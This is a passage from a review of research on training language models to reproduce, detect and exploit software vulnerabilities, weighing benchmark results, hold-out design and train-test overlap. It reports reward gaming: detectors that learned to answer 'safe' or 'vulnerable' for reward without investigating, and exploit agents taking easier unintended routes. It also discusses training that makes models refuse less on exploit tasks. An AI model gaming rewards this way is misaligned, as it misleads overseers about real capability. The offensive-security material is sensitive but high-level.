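*Mastermind* uses many more test tasks, but they differ less from its training tasks. It trains a planner, which writes strategies for another model to carry out, on 260 CyberGym tasks and tests it on 200 others, so the test bugs are new to the planner. The planner is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model from Alibaba.

They split the benchmark by task, however, so bugs from one project can fall on both sides. CyberGym's ten largest projects hold 37.6% of its bugs. If both samples mirror the benchmark, about 98 training tasks and 75 test tasks come from those ten projects, and the planner could have learned their file formats. Both sets also consist entirely of sanitizer crashes. During training, the planner wrote competing strategies under eight prompts, which told it, for example, to assume an array bounds error or a use of already freed memory, but none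 told it to assume a missing permission check.

At test time, the system makes up to eight sequential attempts at a task and keeps notes on what failed. The table gives the share of the 200 tasks solved with and without a planner. A different model carries out the work in each row.

| Model doing the work | Notes, no planner | Notes and untrained planner | Notes and trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
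| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 (Zhipu) | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Models score 12 to 15 points higher with the trained planner than with the untrained one. But the untrained planner made all three models worse than having no planner, so part of that gain only makes up for the loss. Compared with the notes alone, the trained planner adds 4 to 7.5 points. The 95% intervals extend roughly 4 to 7 points either side of each score and overlap in all three comparisons. All three differences favor the trained planner, so the improvement is probably real but modest. In a separate test without the notes, GPT-5.4 mini solved 91 tasks with the trained planner and 85 without one, a gain of three points.

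The notes also contain information that a real target would not provide. They record the milestone each attempt reached, and telling the top two milestones apart requires running the input on both the vulnerable and fixed builds.

*Mastermind* mainly claims transfer between the models that carry out the planner's strategies. The planner trained only with GPT-5.4 mini and then helped the other two models, which shows that its strategies were not specific to one model. Like Xiaomi's test on new scaffolds, this result is useful but lies outside the six distances. The paper leaves open whether the planner would help on another benchmark or a different kind of task.

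### Detectors and the patched version

Studies whose test data differs more from their training data tend to train detectors, which classify code as vulnerable or safe. These studies check each verdict against a label from a public collection, so the code doesn't have to run. Labelled functions are much easier to collect than working programs with oracles, which is probably why these studies can hold out whole projects and bug classes.

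A model can reach a correct verdict for a poor reason. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two data sets built from the same public collections. One pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version, and the other pairs it with an unrelated, ordinary function. For `save_name`, the patched partner would be the same function with a length check, while the unrelated partner might format a date. A model can tell `save_name` from a date formatter by noticing that `save_name` copies text into memory, without understanding the bug.

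Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on these data. Models trained to give only a verdict scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions, but they wrongly flagged many patched functions. Their performance also dropped when the researchers edited the code without changing its behaviour. Huang and colleagues call this reliance on surface features the semantic trap. They also found that detection depended slightly on how much the patch had changed the text. The effect was statistically detectable in all five models, but the correlation was below 0.1, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

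Models that learned to write out their reasoning first showed these symptoms less, but they missed more vulnerabilities. In their reasoning, they still often misread the order in which code runs or invented behaviour for library functions. Their scores seemed not to depend on patch size, but Huang and colleagues caution that this may partly be because the scores were already too low to fall much further.

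These results matter for hold-outs because a detector could do well on an unseen project just by recognizing the kinds of function that tend to contain bugs. A test of transfer therefore needs patched versions of vulnerable functions among its safe examples. In principle, an execution reward prevents this shortcut, because a patched `save_name` won't crash even if it looks like it contains an overflow.

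### Unseen projects

In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored their detector, VulAgentRL, on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and kept training and test projects separate. VulAgentRL starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It investigates a function by querying a code property graph, a map of the whole program that records which functions call which and how data moves between them. Each point on the map has a fixed number, and the model's final report contains a verdict, a bug class and the numbers of the points that support the verdict.

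The small model first learned by imitating investigations by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, filtered for correct verdicts. GRPO followed, with the reward

R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × class

The verdict term is 1 if the verdict matches the label. The class term is 1 for the exact bug class and 0.5 for its nearest relatives. The evidence term is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited points that the teacher also cited) and recall (the share of the teacher's points that the model cited):

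F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model correctly calls a function vulnerable, names the right class and cites four points of evidence, two of which are among the teacher's five. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. The reward is 0.6 for the verdict, 0.09 for the evidence and 0.2 for the class, which adds up to 0.89. A model that guesses the verdict correctly but names the wrong class and cites no evidence gets 0.6.

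Most of the improvement came from the evidence term, which checks the model's reasoning. Rewarding the verdict alone raised the share of pairs with both verdicts correct from 26.4% to 27.7%, while the full reward raised it to 37.8%. The full reward also reduced guessing. The model trained with it called both members of a pair vulnerable in 19.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for the model trained on verdicts alone.

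Li and colleagues tested on two sets of unseen projects. One came from PrimeVul, the public collection that also supplied the training data. The other came from a separate collection and had 648 functions from 217 projects. Assuming equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, the rate at which the model flagged each kind can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Unseen projects from | Training | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference |
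|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | Fine-tuning only | 52.1% | 44.0% | 8.1 points |
| PrimeVul | Plus reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 28.8% | 26.8 points |
| The other collection | Fine-tuning only | 42.3% | 31.5% | 10.8 points |
| The other collection | Plus reinforcement learning | 57.7% | 43.7% | 14.0 points |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the model's false alarms on PrimeVul's unseen projects. On the other collection, the model flagged 15 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions but also 12 points more of the patched ones, so most of the change came from answering "vulnerable" more often. Li and colleagues interpret the second result as better identification of vulnerabilities because precision hardly changed, but the added false alarms make that interpretation too generous. The large improvement on PrimeVul is also uncertain because its test set contains only about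 110 functions.

The paper's main measure, the share of pairs with both verdicts correct, rose from 24.8% to 30.2% on the other collection. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 7B model learned something transferable, but not much. Real code also contains a far smaller share of vulnerable functions than these balanced sets. In a test with 16 safe functions for each vulnerable one, the model's precision was 11.4%, so about eight out of nine alarms were false.

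### Unseen bug classes and an unseen language

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, held out bug classes and a programming language from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using supervised learning only. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generated reasoning about labelled functions, and the smaller model trained on the examples that reached the right answer. The function-level training data covered 18 bug classes in Python and 31 in C and C++. The test added six new classes in Python, 14 in C and C++, and code in Java, the held-out language.

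The table gives F1 scores, here calculated on the detector's findings. The researchers also trained a second version to give answers without any reasoning.

| Version | Python, all classes | Python, unseen classes | C, all classes | C, unseen classes | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Trained on answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

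Training with reasoning appears to carry over to new classes with no loss. The contrast between the two rows is the more convincing evidence, because both versions were tested on the same functions. The answers-only version did better than the reasoning version overall but much worse on the unseen classes, especially in Python, so choosing by overall score alone would have selected the model that generalizes less.

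The absence of any loss is harder to interpret. The Python test contains 142 functions in 24 classes, so if they are evenly spread, the six unseen classes have about 35 functions. In C, the model scores higher on unseen classes than on all classes, which suggests that the unseen ones were easier for it. A proper control would train another copy with those classes included and compare the two copies on the same functions.

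Java is also less new to the model than it seems, because all the Java test functions come from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs whose C and C++ programs were part of the training data. The researchers removed labels and telltale names from the code and deleted any sample that shared a run of 20 tokens between training and test, but that filter would not catch the same programming pattern written in another language. The highest score in the table is for Java, the language the model never trained on, which suggests that the Java test was easy.

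The design also doesn't show whether training on memory errors helps with logic bugs, because the training data already mixed memory errors with flaws such as path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. An unseen class could closely resemble a class in the training data, whether it is a memory error or a logic bug.

Nie and colleagues then placed the model in an agent scaffold and tested it on five whole projects absent from its fine-tuning data, including the web server Nginx and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. DARPA had modified these projects for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug-finding. The agent found roughly as many of the known vulnerabilities as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the same scaffold, with fewer false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of FreeRDP's 3,347 target functions. The scoring was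 lenient, since a vulnerability counted as found if the agent flagged any function that the official fix changed, whatever reason it gave. The agent also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular projects. These results are good evidence that the detector works on new codebases, but weaker evidence that training caused the transfer, because the paper does not report the same project tests for the untrained model.

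Adding reinforcement learning made the model worse. Nie and colleagues rewarded it for matching the label, with the highest reward for also naming the right class, and it began to miss many more vulnerabilities. Their explanation is that naming the exact class was hard, so calling the code safe became the less risky answer. In VulAgentRL, rewarding only verdicts instead pushed the model toward calling everything vulnerable. Both models learned an answer that earned a high reward without investigation, and the details of the reward determined which one.

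### What the starting model already knew

Gemma's perfect score on the Docker scenario shows a problem with every hold-out in these studies. Researchers can keep a family out of the security training, but not out of the general training that came before. If Normann and colleagues had started from Gemma, it would have solved the withheld scenario before security training began, and the experiment could have reported complete success on an unseen family without any transfer. A larger starting model may also need less of what the training teaches. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, without any special training, solved 51.7% of the benchmark attempts, compared with 40.8% for the 4B model. But Qwen3 8B solved only 30.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

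Nie and colleagues repeated their training on different starting models. Replacing the 7B model with Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, raised the F1 score from 0.730 to 0.798 in Python and from 0.601 to 0.649 in C and C++, but lowered it from 0.849 to 0.837 in Java. A 32B model from the older generation raised the C and C++ score to 0.683 and left Java almost unchanged at 0.851. In these results, the starting model mattered most in the languages covered by the training and had little effect in Java, which the training didn't cover. The paper's two tables give different Java scores for the same 7B model (0.870 and 0.849), so differences of one or two points are too small to interpret.

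A model's starting behaviour matters as well as its knowledge. When Li and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied GRPO directly, the model never queried the code graph during training. All its attempts in a group were equally uninformed, so GRPO had no better investigation to reinforce. Normann and colleagues included an imitation stage for the same reason, and it produced 38 points of their model's 52-point gain. Reported effects of "reinforcement learning" in this field therefore usually combine imitation and reinforcement, and only the gain after the imitation stage can be attributed to the reward.

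### Execution rewards against labels and graphs

The studies with execution rewards test on tasks closer to their training tasks than the detector studies do. *Mastermind* tests on new bugs, probably in many of the same projects. Normann and colleagues test on new machines from families used in training, plus one family held out of training. The detector studies hold out hundreds of projects, 20 bug classes and a language.

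The Linux experiment is still cleaner than the detector studies in two respects. It has the strictest separation of the five, because its researchers controlled the programs that generated the training data, and it counts a success only when the agent really gains root. The detectors' scores depend on labels that are sometimes wrong. Nie and colleagues discarded many PrimeVul functions because of wrong labels or missing context, and describe a "patched" function that was only partly fixed and contained a new vulnerability. Some of the errors Li and colleagues counted on PrimeVul may therefore have been correct verdicts.

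Execution-rewarded training and detector training also leave different skills unpractised. Every machine in the Linux experiment is exploitable, and every CyberGym task contains the bug it describes, so an agent trained on them never has to conclude that there is nothing to find. Such an agent might report bugs that don't exist in a new project, even if its ability to exploit real ones transferred perfectly. Neither study measures false reports on sound software. Detectors do practise deciding whether code is sound, but they can be right without being able to demonstrate the flaw, so even a detector with a perfect score might be unable to trigger a single bug.

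None of the five studies trains the same starting model with execution rewards and with label rewards, then tests both versions on the same unseen tasks. The studies also differ in model size, task and scoring, so they don't show that execution rewards caused the weak result on Docker or that labels caused the good result on unseen classes. Li and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of rewards because their versions share a starting model and a test set, but all of their rewards come from labels and the teacher's evidence.

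None of the five designs tests transfer from crashes to logic bugs, either. *Mastermind* trains on crashes and tests on other crashes, and the Linux experiment trains on careless settings and tests on another careless setting. Nie and colleagues mixed memory errors with other flaws in training from the start. The Linux result does show that an execution reward can teach a model about flaws that never cause a crash, provided that the oracle is a secret rather than a sanitizer. The one family withheld from training in that experiment is the closest these studies come to a held-out logic bug, and the trained model solved it in two of ten attempts.

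## Benchmark scores of models trained to reproduce memory errors

The hold-out experiments used fairly small models, and the ones with execution rewards tested them on tasks close to the training tasks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 family provides evidence at a much larger scale. Xiaomi trained its two models, Flash and Pro, to reproduce known memory errors as a small part of a very large training run, then scored them on that task and on public benchmarks with harder targets and goals. Xiaomi wasn't trying to measure transfer and held nothing out to do so, so each score is evidence of transfer only to the extent that the benchmark differs from the training tasks.

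### The trained task

Xiaomi's security tasks reward the agent only for causing a crash of the stated type in the stated function. Unlike in CyberGym, the agent gets the compiled program and can run it under a debugger to inspect the memory. These tasks made up 4% of the reinforcement learning, or about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts per training step.

Xiaomi chose reproduction partly because OSS-Fuzz offers tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, more than are available for any other security task. It also describes reproduction as a foundation for exploit development, privilege escalation and capture-the-flag challenges. If that is right, training on reproduction should raise scores on those tasks.

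### Four public benchmarks

CyberGym is the benchmark most similar to the training. It uses the same source of bugs and the same goal, so a high score on it is mainly evidence that the training worked.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 known bugs: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the part of Firefox that runs a website's code) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the relevant source folders, the type of bug and the expected error, but not the faulty function or a triggering input. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer. The input in an OSS-Fuzz task is usually a file that a small ready-made program reads, whereas here the agent has to write a JavaScript program that steers the browser's compiler into a rare state, or a C program that makes the right series of requests to the kernel. The goal is still to trigger a memory error of a known type, but the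 codebases run to millions of lines and the agent has to find the faulty code itself.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the benchmark behind Brumley's argument that causing a crash is far from taking control. The agent gets one of 41 V8 bugs with a description and the developers' fix, so it has little to search for. Of the 16 graded achievements, five cover reaching and triggering the bug, nine cover gaining capabilities inside or outside V8's sandbox, and two cover taking control. The browser's normal defences stay on.

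The task in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the furthest from the trained task. Xiaomi's models learned to produce an input that triggers a bug. Here the agent starts with such an input and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code of its choice and reads a secret. The 898 tasks cover 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Standard defences are off in the main results. A second agent checks that the exploit used the intended bug, because agents often find an easier way in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, but only 157 of them through the intended bug.

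The table gives Xiaomi's scores in percent. The previous-generation model is V2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the best closed model listed on all three benchmarks that include a closed model.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a described memory error | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | none |
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger a bug of a given type in a browser engine or kernel | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
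| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible from a known V8 bug towards control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a triggering input into a working exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Every score rose, including those on tasks that the security reward never covered. A score of 0.2% on ExploitGym is about two solved tasks out of 898, and 17.8% is about 160.

### The share of the gap that Pro closed

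A rise of 49 points on one benchmark and 18 on another are hard to compare, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. One way to put them on a common scale is to ask how much of the distance to a strong reference model the new model covered:

share of gap closed = (after − before) / (reference − before)

With V2.5 Pro as "before", V2.6 Pro as "after" and GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, the results are:

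- SEC-bench Pro: (66.3 − 17.7) / (79.1 − 17.7) = 48.6 / 61.4, or about 79%
- ExploitBench: (47.9 − 16.6) / (78.5 − 16.6) = 31.3 / 61.9, or about 51%
- ExploitGym: (17.8 − 0.2) / (30.3 − 0.2) = 17.6 / 30.1, or about 58%

Pro closed most of the gap on the benchmark where the agent still has to trigger a bug, and a little over half on the two that involve exploits. This is what one would expect if practice at reproducing memory errors helped most on similar tasks. But Pro closed more of the gap on ExploitGym, which never gives credit for triggering a bug, than on ExploitBench, which does. Similarity to the training task alone would predict the reverse.

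The share of the gap that Pro closed also depends on the reference score. On ExploitGym, Pro closed 80% of the gap to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 22.1, but only 18% of the gap to a perfect score. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The closed models' scores may also be too low. Xiaomi ran them at their highest reasoning setting but doesn't say whether their safety filters were on. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked it before its first action in 88% of cases. If filters also lowered the reference scores, the true gaps are wider and Pro closed a smaller share of them.

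Applying the same formula to benchmarks unrelated to security reveals a more serious problem. Xiaomi lists all the necessary scores for ten coding and general benchmarks, and the median share of the gap that Pro closed on them is about 93%. It closed 96% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and 57% on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. On two benchmarks it overtook the best closed model, so its share is above 100%.

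V2.6 Pro therefore caught up less on security than on most other work. The security training may still have helped, since exploits may be harder to learn. But V2.6 Pro made no extra gain on the security benchmarks that only the security tasks could explain.

### Equal at reproduction, unequal at exploits

Comparing the two model sizes is more informative. Flash has 310 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and Pro has about 1.02 trillion. On CyberGym they score 95.1 and 94.0. Both solve nearly everything there, so a difference in ability might not show up in their scores. But their scores are also close, at 77.2 and 80.2, on Xiaomi's in-house benchmark, MiMo Cyber Bench, where neither model is near the maximum.

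Flash and Pro are about equal at reproducing bugs, but Flash reaches 72% of Pro's score on SEC-bench Pro, 53% on ExploitBench and 34% on ExploitGym. This suggests that skill at reproducing bugs is not enough to make a model good at exploiting them.

Ordinary coding ability doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Flash reaches at least 82% of Pro's score on every coding and general benchmark with scores for both models, and 94% on DeepSWE. There are two plausible explanations for why Pro is so much better at exploits. The first is that exploit development relies on detailed facts about how particular systems arrange memory and how their defences work, and a larger model can store more of them. Gemma's success with Docker, where the much smaller Qwen model usually failed even after training, fits this explanation.

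Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance of success at each. A model that succeeds 84% of the time at each step completes the exploit in about 18% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 75% of the time completes it in about 6%. These completion rates are close to Pro's and Flash's scores on ExploitGym. Under these assumptions, Pro would need only a modest advantage in general reliability to solve three times as many tasks. Real exploits don't have ten equally hard steps, but most do require a series of steps to succeed.

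Neither explanation rules out a contribution from the security training. Practice at reproducing memory errors might teach both models part of the skill of writing exploits, but only the larger one may have the knowledge or reliability to build on it. Or the practice might contribute nothing, and Pro's lead might come entirely from its size. Both accounts predict the scores in the table, and only a training run without the security tasks could show which is right.

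### Triggering a bug and what comes after

Lee and Brumley's results for other models also show that the ability to trigger bugs can differ from the ability to exploit them. Each model made three attempts at each of the 41 bugs, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model's best results reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Powers inside the sandbox | Powers outside it | Full control |
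|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini triggered fewer bugs than GPT-5.5 but gained powers inside the sandbox on more of them. Kimi triggered 16 and got no further with any. In the paper, Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 bugs, well below the 30 that Brumley gave in his talk. GPT-5.5 did so only once, using OpenAI's own scaffold. These figures are from May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Xiaomi's table suggests that closed models have since improved greatly.

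Xiaomi doesn't explain how it turned the 16 achievements into a percentage. If the score is the average share of achievements earned, a model that reached and triggered every bug but did nothing more would score 5/16, or 31%. Flash's 25.3 could then come entirely from the trained skill, but at least 16.6 of Pro's 47.9 points would have to come from later stages. That would be evidence that Pro can do more than its security reward taught, but it wouldn't show where Pro learned to do so.

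The benchmark also contains bugs that don't reliably crash. V8 includes a compiler that translates a website's code into machine code while it runs. A bug in this compiler often produces wrong instructions without any immediate misuse of memory, and Lee and Brumley found that sanitizers and comparisons of crashes usually miss such bugs. None of the eight publicly available models gained powers inside the sandbox from one of these bugs, though several did from a family of bugs that crash more readily. Mythos Preview exploited some of the compiler bugs. A separate score for them would show whether crash training helps with flaws a crash oracle doesn't detect, but Xiaomi reports only a total.

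### Everything else that changed between versions

No run without the security tasks exists, and comparing V2.5 with V2.6 is a poor substitute. Xiaomi describes new training at several stages before reinforcement learning, including training on many recordings of agents at work and extending the amount of text the model can handle at once. After reinforcement learning, the model went through another stage in which it learned from several specialized teacher models. The scores in the table were measured after that last stage, so they don't show the direct result of reinforcement learning.

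The DeepSWE scores show how much the training stages before reinforcement learning can matter. V2.5 Pro scored 19.0, while V2.6 Pro scored 58.4 when its reinforcement learning began and 72.6 when it ended. About three-quarters of the improvement between generations therefore came before reinforcement learning. Xiaomi gives no equivalent starting scores for ExploitGym, ExploitBench or SEC-bench Pro. If the same proportion held there, reinforcement learning would account for about a quarter of the gains, and the 4% of its tasks that were security tasks would account for some part of that quarter.

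Training can also raise an exploit score by making a model less likely to refuse or give up. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, apparently because Opus 4.7 often decided early that a bug could not be exploited and stopped. Each of Xiaomi's security tasks has a solution and rewards the model for finding it. A model that learns from such tasks to keep trying and not to refuse would do better on ExploitGym even if it knew no more about exploits, so the training would still transfer, but through persistence rather than technical skill.

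Time limits have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues report that on the V8 part of SEC-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22% of all tasks but 61% of those it finished within 90 minutes. General training that makes an agent quicker could therefore raise its score without making it better at finding bugs. Xiaomi's training rewards shorter solutions in several ways, mostly on coding tasks.

### Shared sources and a corrected test

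The CyberGym result needs the most caution. Xiaomi says it corrected the benchmark's flawed environments with the method it uses for its own training tasks. It objected to the differential check and also found many of CyberGym's descriptions too vague or wrong. But Xiaomi doesn't list the changes. If they include new descriptions, the model received the exact error type and function during the test, as it did in training. The resulting scores of 94.0 and 95.1 can't be compared with other groups' scores on the original version, and they come close to measuring performance on the training task itself.

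The differential check can be much worse on other targets than it is on CyberGym. Lee and colleagues found that it would have rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions to their browser and kernel tasks. They instead use a language-model judge, which is given each input's behavior on the vulnerable, fixed and newest versions. The check would also have changed the ranking of the models, because it rejected more of the strongest agents' solutions than of other agents'.

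V2.5 Pro scored 40.0 on CyberGym and 0.0 on Xiaomi's in-house MiMo Cyber Bench, although both test reproduction. Xiaomi may have built its benchmark from tasks that this older model had failed, which would explain the 0.0. If so, the jump from 0 to 80 partly reflects how Xiaomi chose the tasks, because any different model would probably solve some of them.

Training and test bugs may also overlap. Xiaomi's training bugs and CyberGym's test bugs both come from OSS-Fuzz, and Xiaomi doesn't describe removing CyberGym's bugs, or other bugs from the same projects, from the training tasks. The overlap may extend to ExploitGym, because most of its 520 bugs in ordinary programs come from OSS-Fuzz through CyberGym's collection. ExploitGym requires more than triggering the bug, but a model that had practised triggering it would already know the program and the flaw. Those 520 bugs make up 58% of the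 benchmark and are its easiest part. They provided between 59% and 70% of the successes of the three strongest models that Wang and colleagues tested. Xiaomi's model could have solved all of its roughly 160 ExploitGym tasks without exploiting any browser or kernel bugs.

SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench are safer in this respect because their bugs come mainly from the public bug trackers of the browser makers and from two Google programmes that collect kernel flaws. They are still not independent of each other or of ExploitGym, since all three include V8 bugs, and ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro draw on the same two kernel collections. A model that happened to be good at V8 would score higher on all three, so gains on all three are weaker evidence of broad skill than gains on three unrelated benchmarks would be.

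Newer models' general training data may also include more write-ups of the tested bugs. Lee and Brumley published their benchmark in May 2026, along with recordings of the public models' attempts, and V2.6 came out later than V2.5. It is not known whether this affected the scores, or by how much.

### A cleaner experiment on a small model

In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi did separate security training from the rest. It fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B on recordings from the large MiMo models, then trained four copies with reinforcement learning, one each for coding, security, general office work and web design. The security copy trained on about 1,000 reproduction tasks, which Xiaomi has released.

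On a small version of the in-house security benchmark, the original model scored 5.7%, the fine-tuned one 31.3% and the security copy 47.0%. The last 15.7 points came from security rewards alone, and no figure for the large models isolates the effect of those rewards. The 25.6-point gain from fine-tuning is harder to attribute because security recordings made up 14% of the fine-tuning data, and the rest showed agents doing other things that could also help, such as reading code and running commands.

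But Xiaomi tested the security copy only on tasks drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks, so the result covers only the shortest of the six distances. It isn't clear whether the test set contained projects absent from training.

The copy trained on general office work was tested on a wider range of tasks. It was trained on knowledge-work tasks graded against a list of criteria, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of technical tasks that agents solve by typing commands, rose from 37.1% to 52.8%. Reinforcement learning on one kind of agent task can evidently improve a model at a rather different kind. Security agents do much of their work at a command line, so this result supports the possibility that the large models' security gains came from their other training.

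Xiaomi published each copy's results only for that copy's own field. Running all four copies on every benchmark would be a much better test and would require no new training. It would show whether the coding copy improves at reproducing bugs, and whether the security copy improves at coding or at the early stages of ExploitBench. A 9B model might score close to zero on exploits whatever its training, so results on SEC-bench Pro and easier tasks would probably be more informative.

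### OpenAegis and the question of overlap

OpenAegis, which Yang and colleagues trained with CyberFactory, is a second model trained on reproduction. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, on execution-filtered recordings produced by GLM 5.2, and used no reinforcement learning. With an hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym, while the original model solved 29.6%. OpenAegis also beat two larger general models in the same scaffold, Kimi K2.7 at 51.7% and its teacher GLM 5.2 at 43.3%.

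Yang and colleagues compared a model with its own starting point and changed only the fine-tuning, which makes theirs a better comparison than the one between two generations in Xiaomi's table. The fine-tuning data also included repairing bugs and answering questions about security, so the gain is not purely an effect of practising reproduction. The score depends partly on the scaffold. OpenAegis reached 58.1% when the scaffold summarized its notes as its memory filled up and 52.1% when it kept the full history.

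The larger uncertainty is whether the test bugs were new to the model. Its training tasks draw on ARVO, the collection that supplied about 91% of CyberGym's bugs. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they removed CyberGym's bugs from the training data. The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a fraction f of the test bugs appeared in training, the measured score is

score = f × (success on seen bugs) + (1 − f) × (success on new bugs)

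In the worst case, they kept every CyberGym bug in ARVO. The teacher, with its written procedure, solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks per attempt. One attempt at each ARVO bug would therefore have put about 42% of the test set into the training recordings. Suppose the trained model solved 95% of those bugs and had not improved at all on the others. It would score

0.42 × 95% + 0.58 × 29.6% = 57%

which is almost exactly what OpenAegis scored. This doesn't show that overlap caused the gain. Yang and colleagues may have removed the shared bugs without mentioning it, and a model may not remember 95% of what it has seen. The teacher probably also solved the easier bugs, so an unimproved model would solve fewer than 29.6% of the rest. The calculation shows only that the published score can't distinguish a large general improvement from memory of the test. Yang and colleagues say they have released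 the training tasks, so other researchers could compare them with CyberGym's list and score the new bugs separately.

The recordings of OpenAegis's attempts are evidence that it learned more than particular answers. Its use of exploration tools, part of the procedure it learned from its teacher, rose from 0.01 to 1.32 calls per attempt. It compiled programs with a sanitizer 1,795 times, compared with 155 for the original model, and it submitted five or more inputs for a task in 2.0% of attempts, down from 10.4%. Memorizing inputs alone probably would not produce these changes, although the model could have copied the habits along with the answers.

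Habits like these should carry over to unfamiliar C and C++ projects that already have a program for feeding them inputs, but they look less useful elsewhere. Yang and colleagues write that OpenAegis would start with a fuzzer on some targets that still call for building an input by hand, which suggests that the learned procedure relies heavily on fuzzing. A fuzzer detects only visible failures, so it would find nothing wrong with `read_invoice`. SEC-bench Pro forbids fuzzers, so it would be a good test of how skilled OpenAegis is without this procedure, but Yang and colleagues report results for OpenAegis only on CyberGym.

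## Agents trained on capture-the-flag challenges and tested elsewhere

Capture-the-flag competitions cover a much wider range of flaws than training on crashes, which gives a model practice with one family. A single oracle can check every challenge because each one ends in a secret string, the flag. Organisers usually sort challenges into six categories. Cryptography challenges hide the flag behind a weak cipher or a badly chosen key. Binary exploitation challenges supply a program that usually contains a memory error. In reverse engineering, players work out what a compiled program does, and in forensics they search files such as images or recordings of network traffic. Web challenges are deliberately flawed websites, and the miscellaneous category covers everything else.

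A flag can reward finding a flaw that no sanitizer detects, as in some cryptography puzzles. An RSA key, a common type of encryption key, contains a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In real keys this number has hundreds of digits, so factoring it alone is infeasible. But if two users' software picked the same prime, a computer can quickly find it by computing the largest number that divides both public numbers. For 77 and 91, that is 7, which gives 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. Both keys work normally and no program crashes. The flaw is a broken rule, as in `read_invoice`, though this rule is standard in textbooks and the invoice rule is specific to one store. Muzsai and colleagues include shared primes among their 50 types of training puzzle, along with insecure session tokens, the strings a website uses to identify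 logged-in users.

Challenges are also easier than real software for reasons unrelated to the type of flaw. Each one has a known solution, like the practice machines in the Linux experiment, and usually has much less code than a CyberGym project. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents that attack systems to test their security, and concluded that competition-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability.

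### Real and simulated recordings

CTF-Dojo, the source of the 486 verified recordings mentioned earlier, contains 658 challenges from 50 competitions, and each challenge runs in its own container. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, two open models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, attempted the challenges and together solved 274. For 150 challenges, the researchers gave the models a competitor's published solution as a hint, with the flag removed. They deleted the hints from the recordings, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on at most two recordings per challenge.

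Much the same team also built a training set without running any challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played a competitor who saw only the challenge. Another copy, which had the write-up and the flag, played the computer, inventing a plausible response to each command and sometimes adding a short hint when the player got stuck. The prompt told the player to make mistakes on purpose and to treat the challenge's name and description as possible clues. Looking for such clues is useful in competitions but not when searching an image library for bugs. The researchers kept attempts that ended with the right flag, passed further checks and were short enough to train on, which left 9,464.

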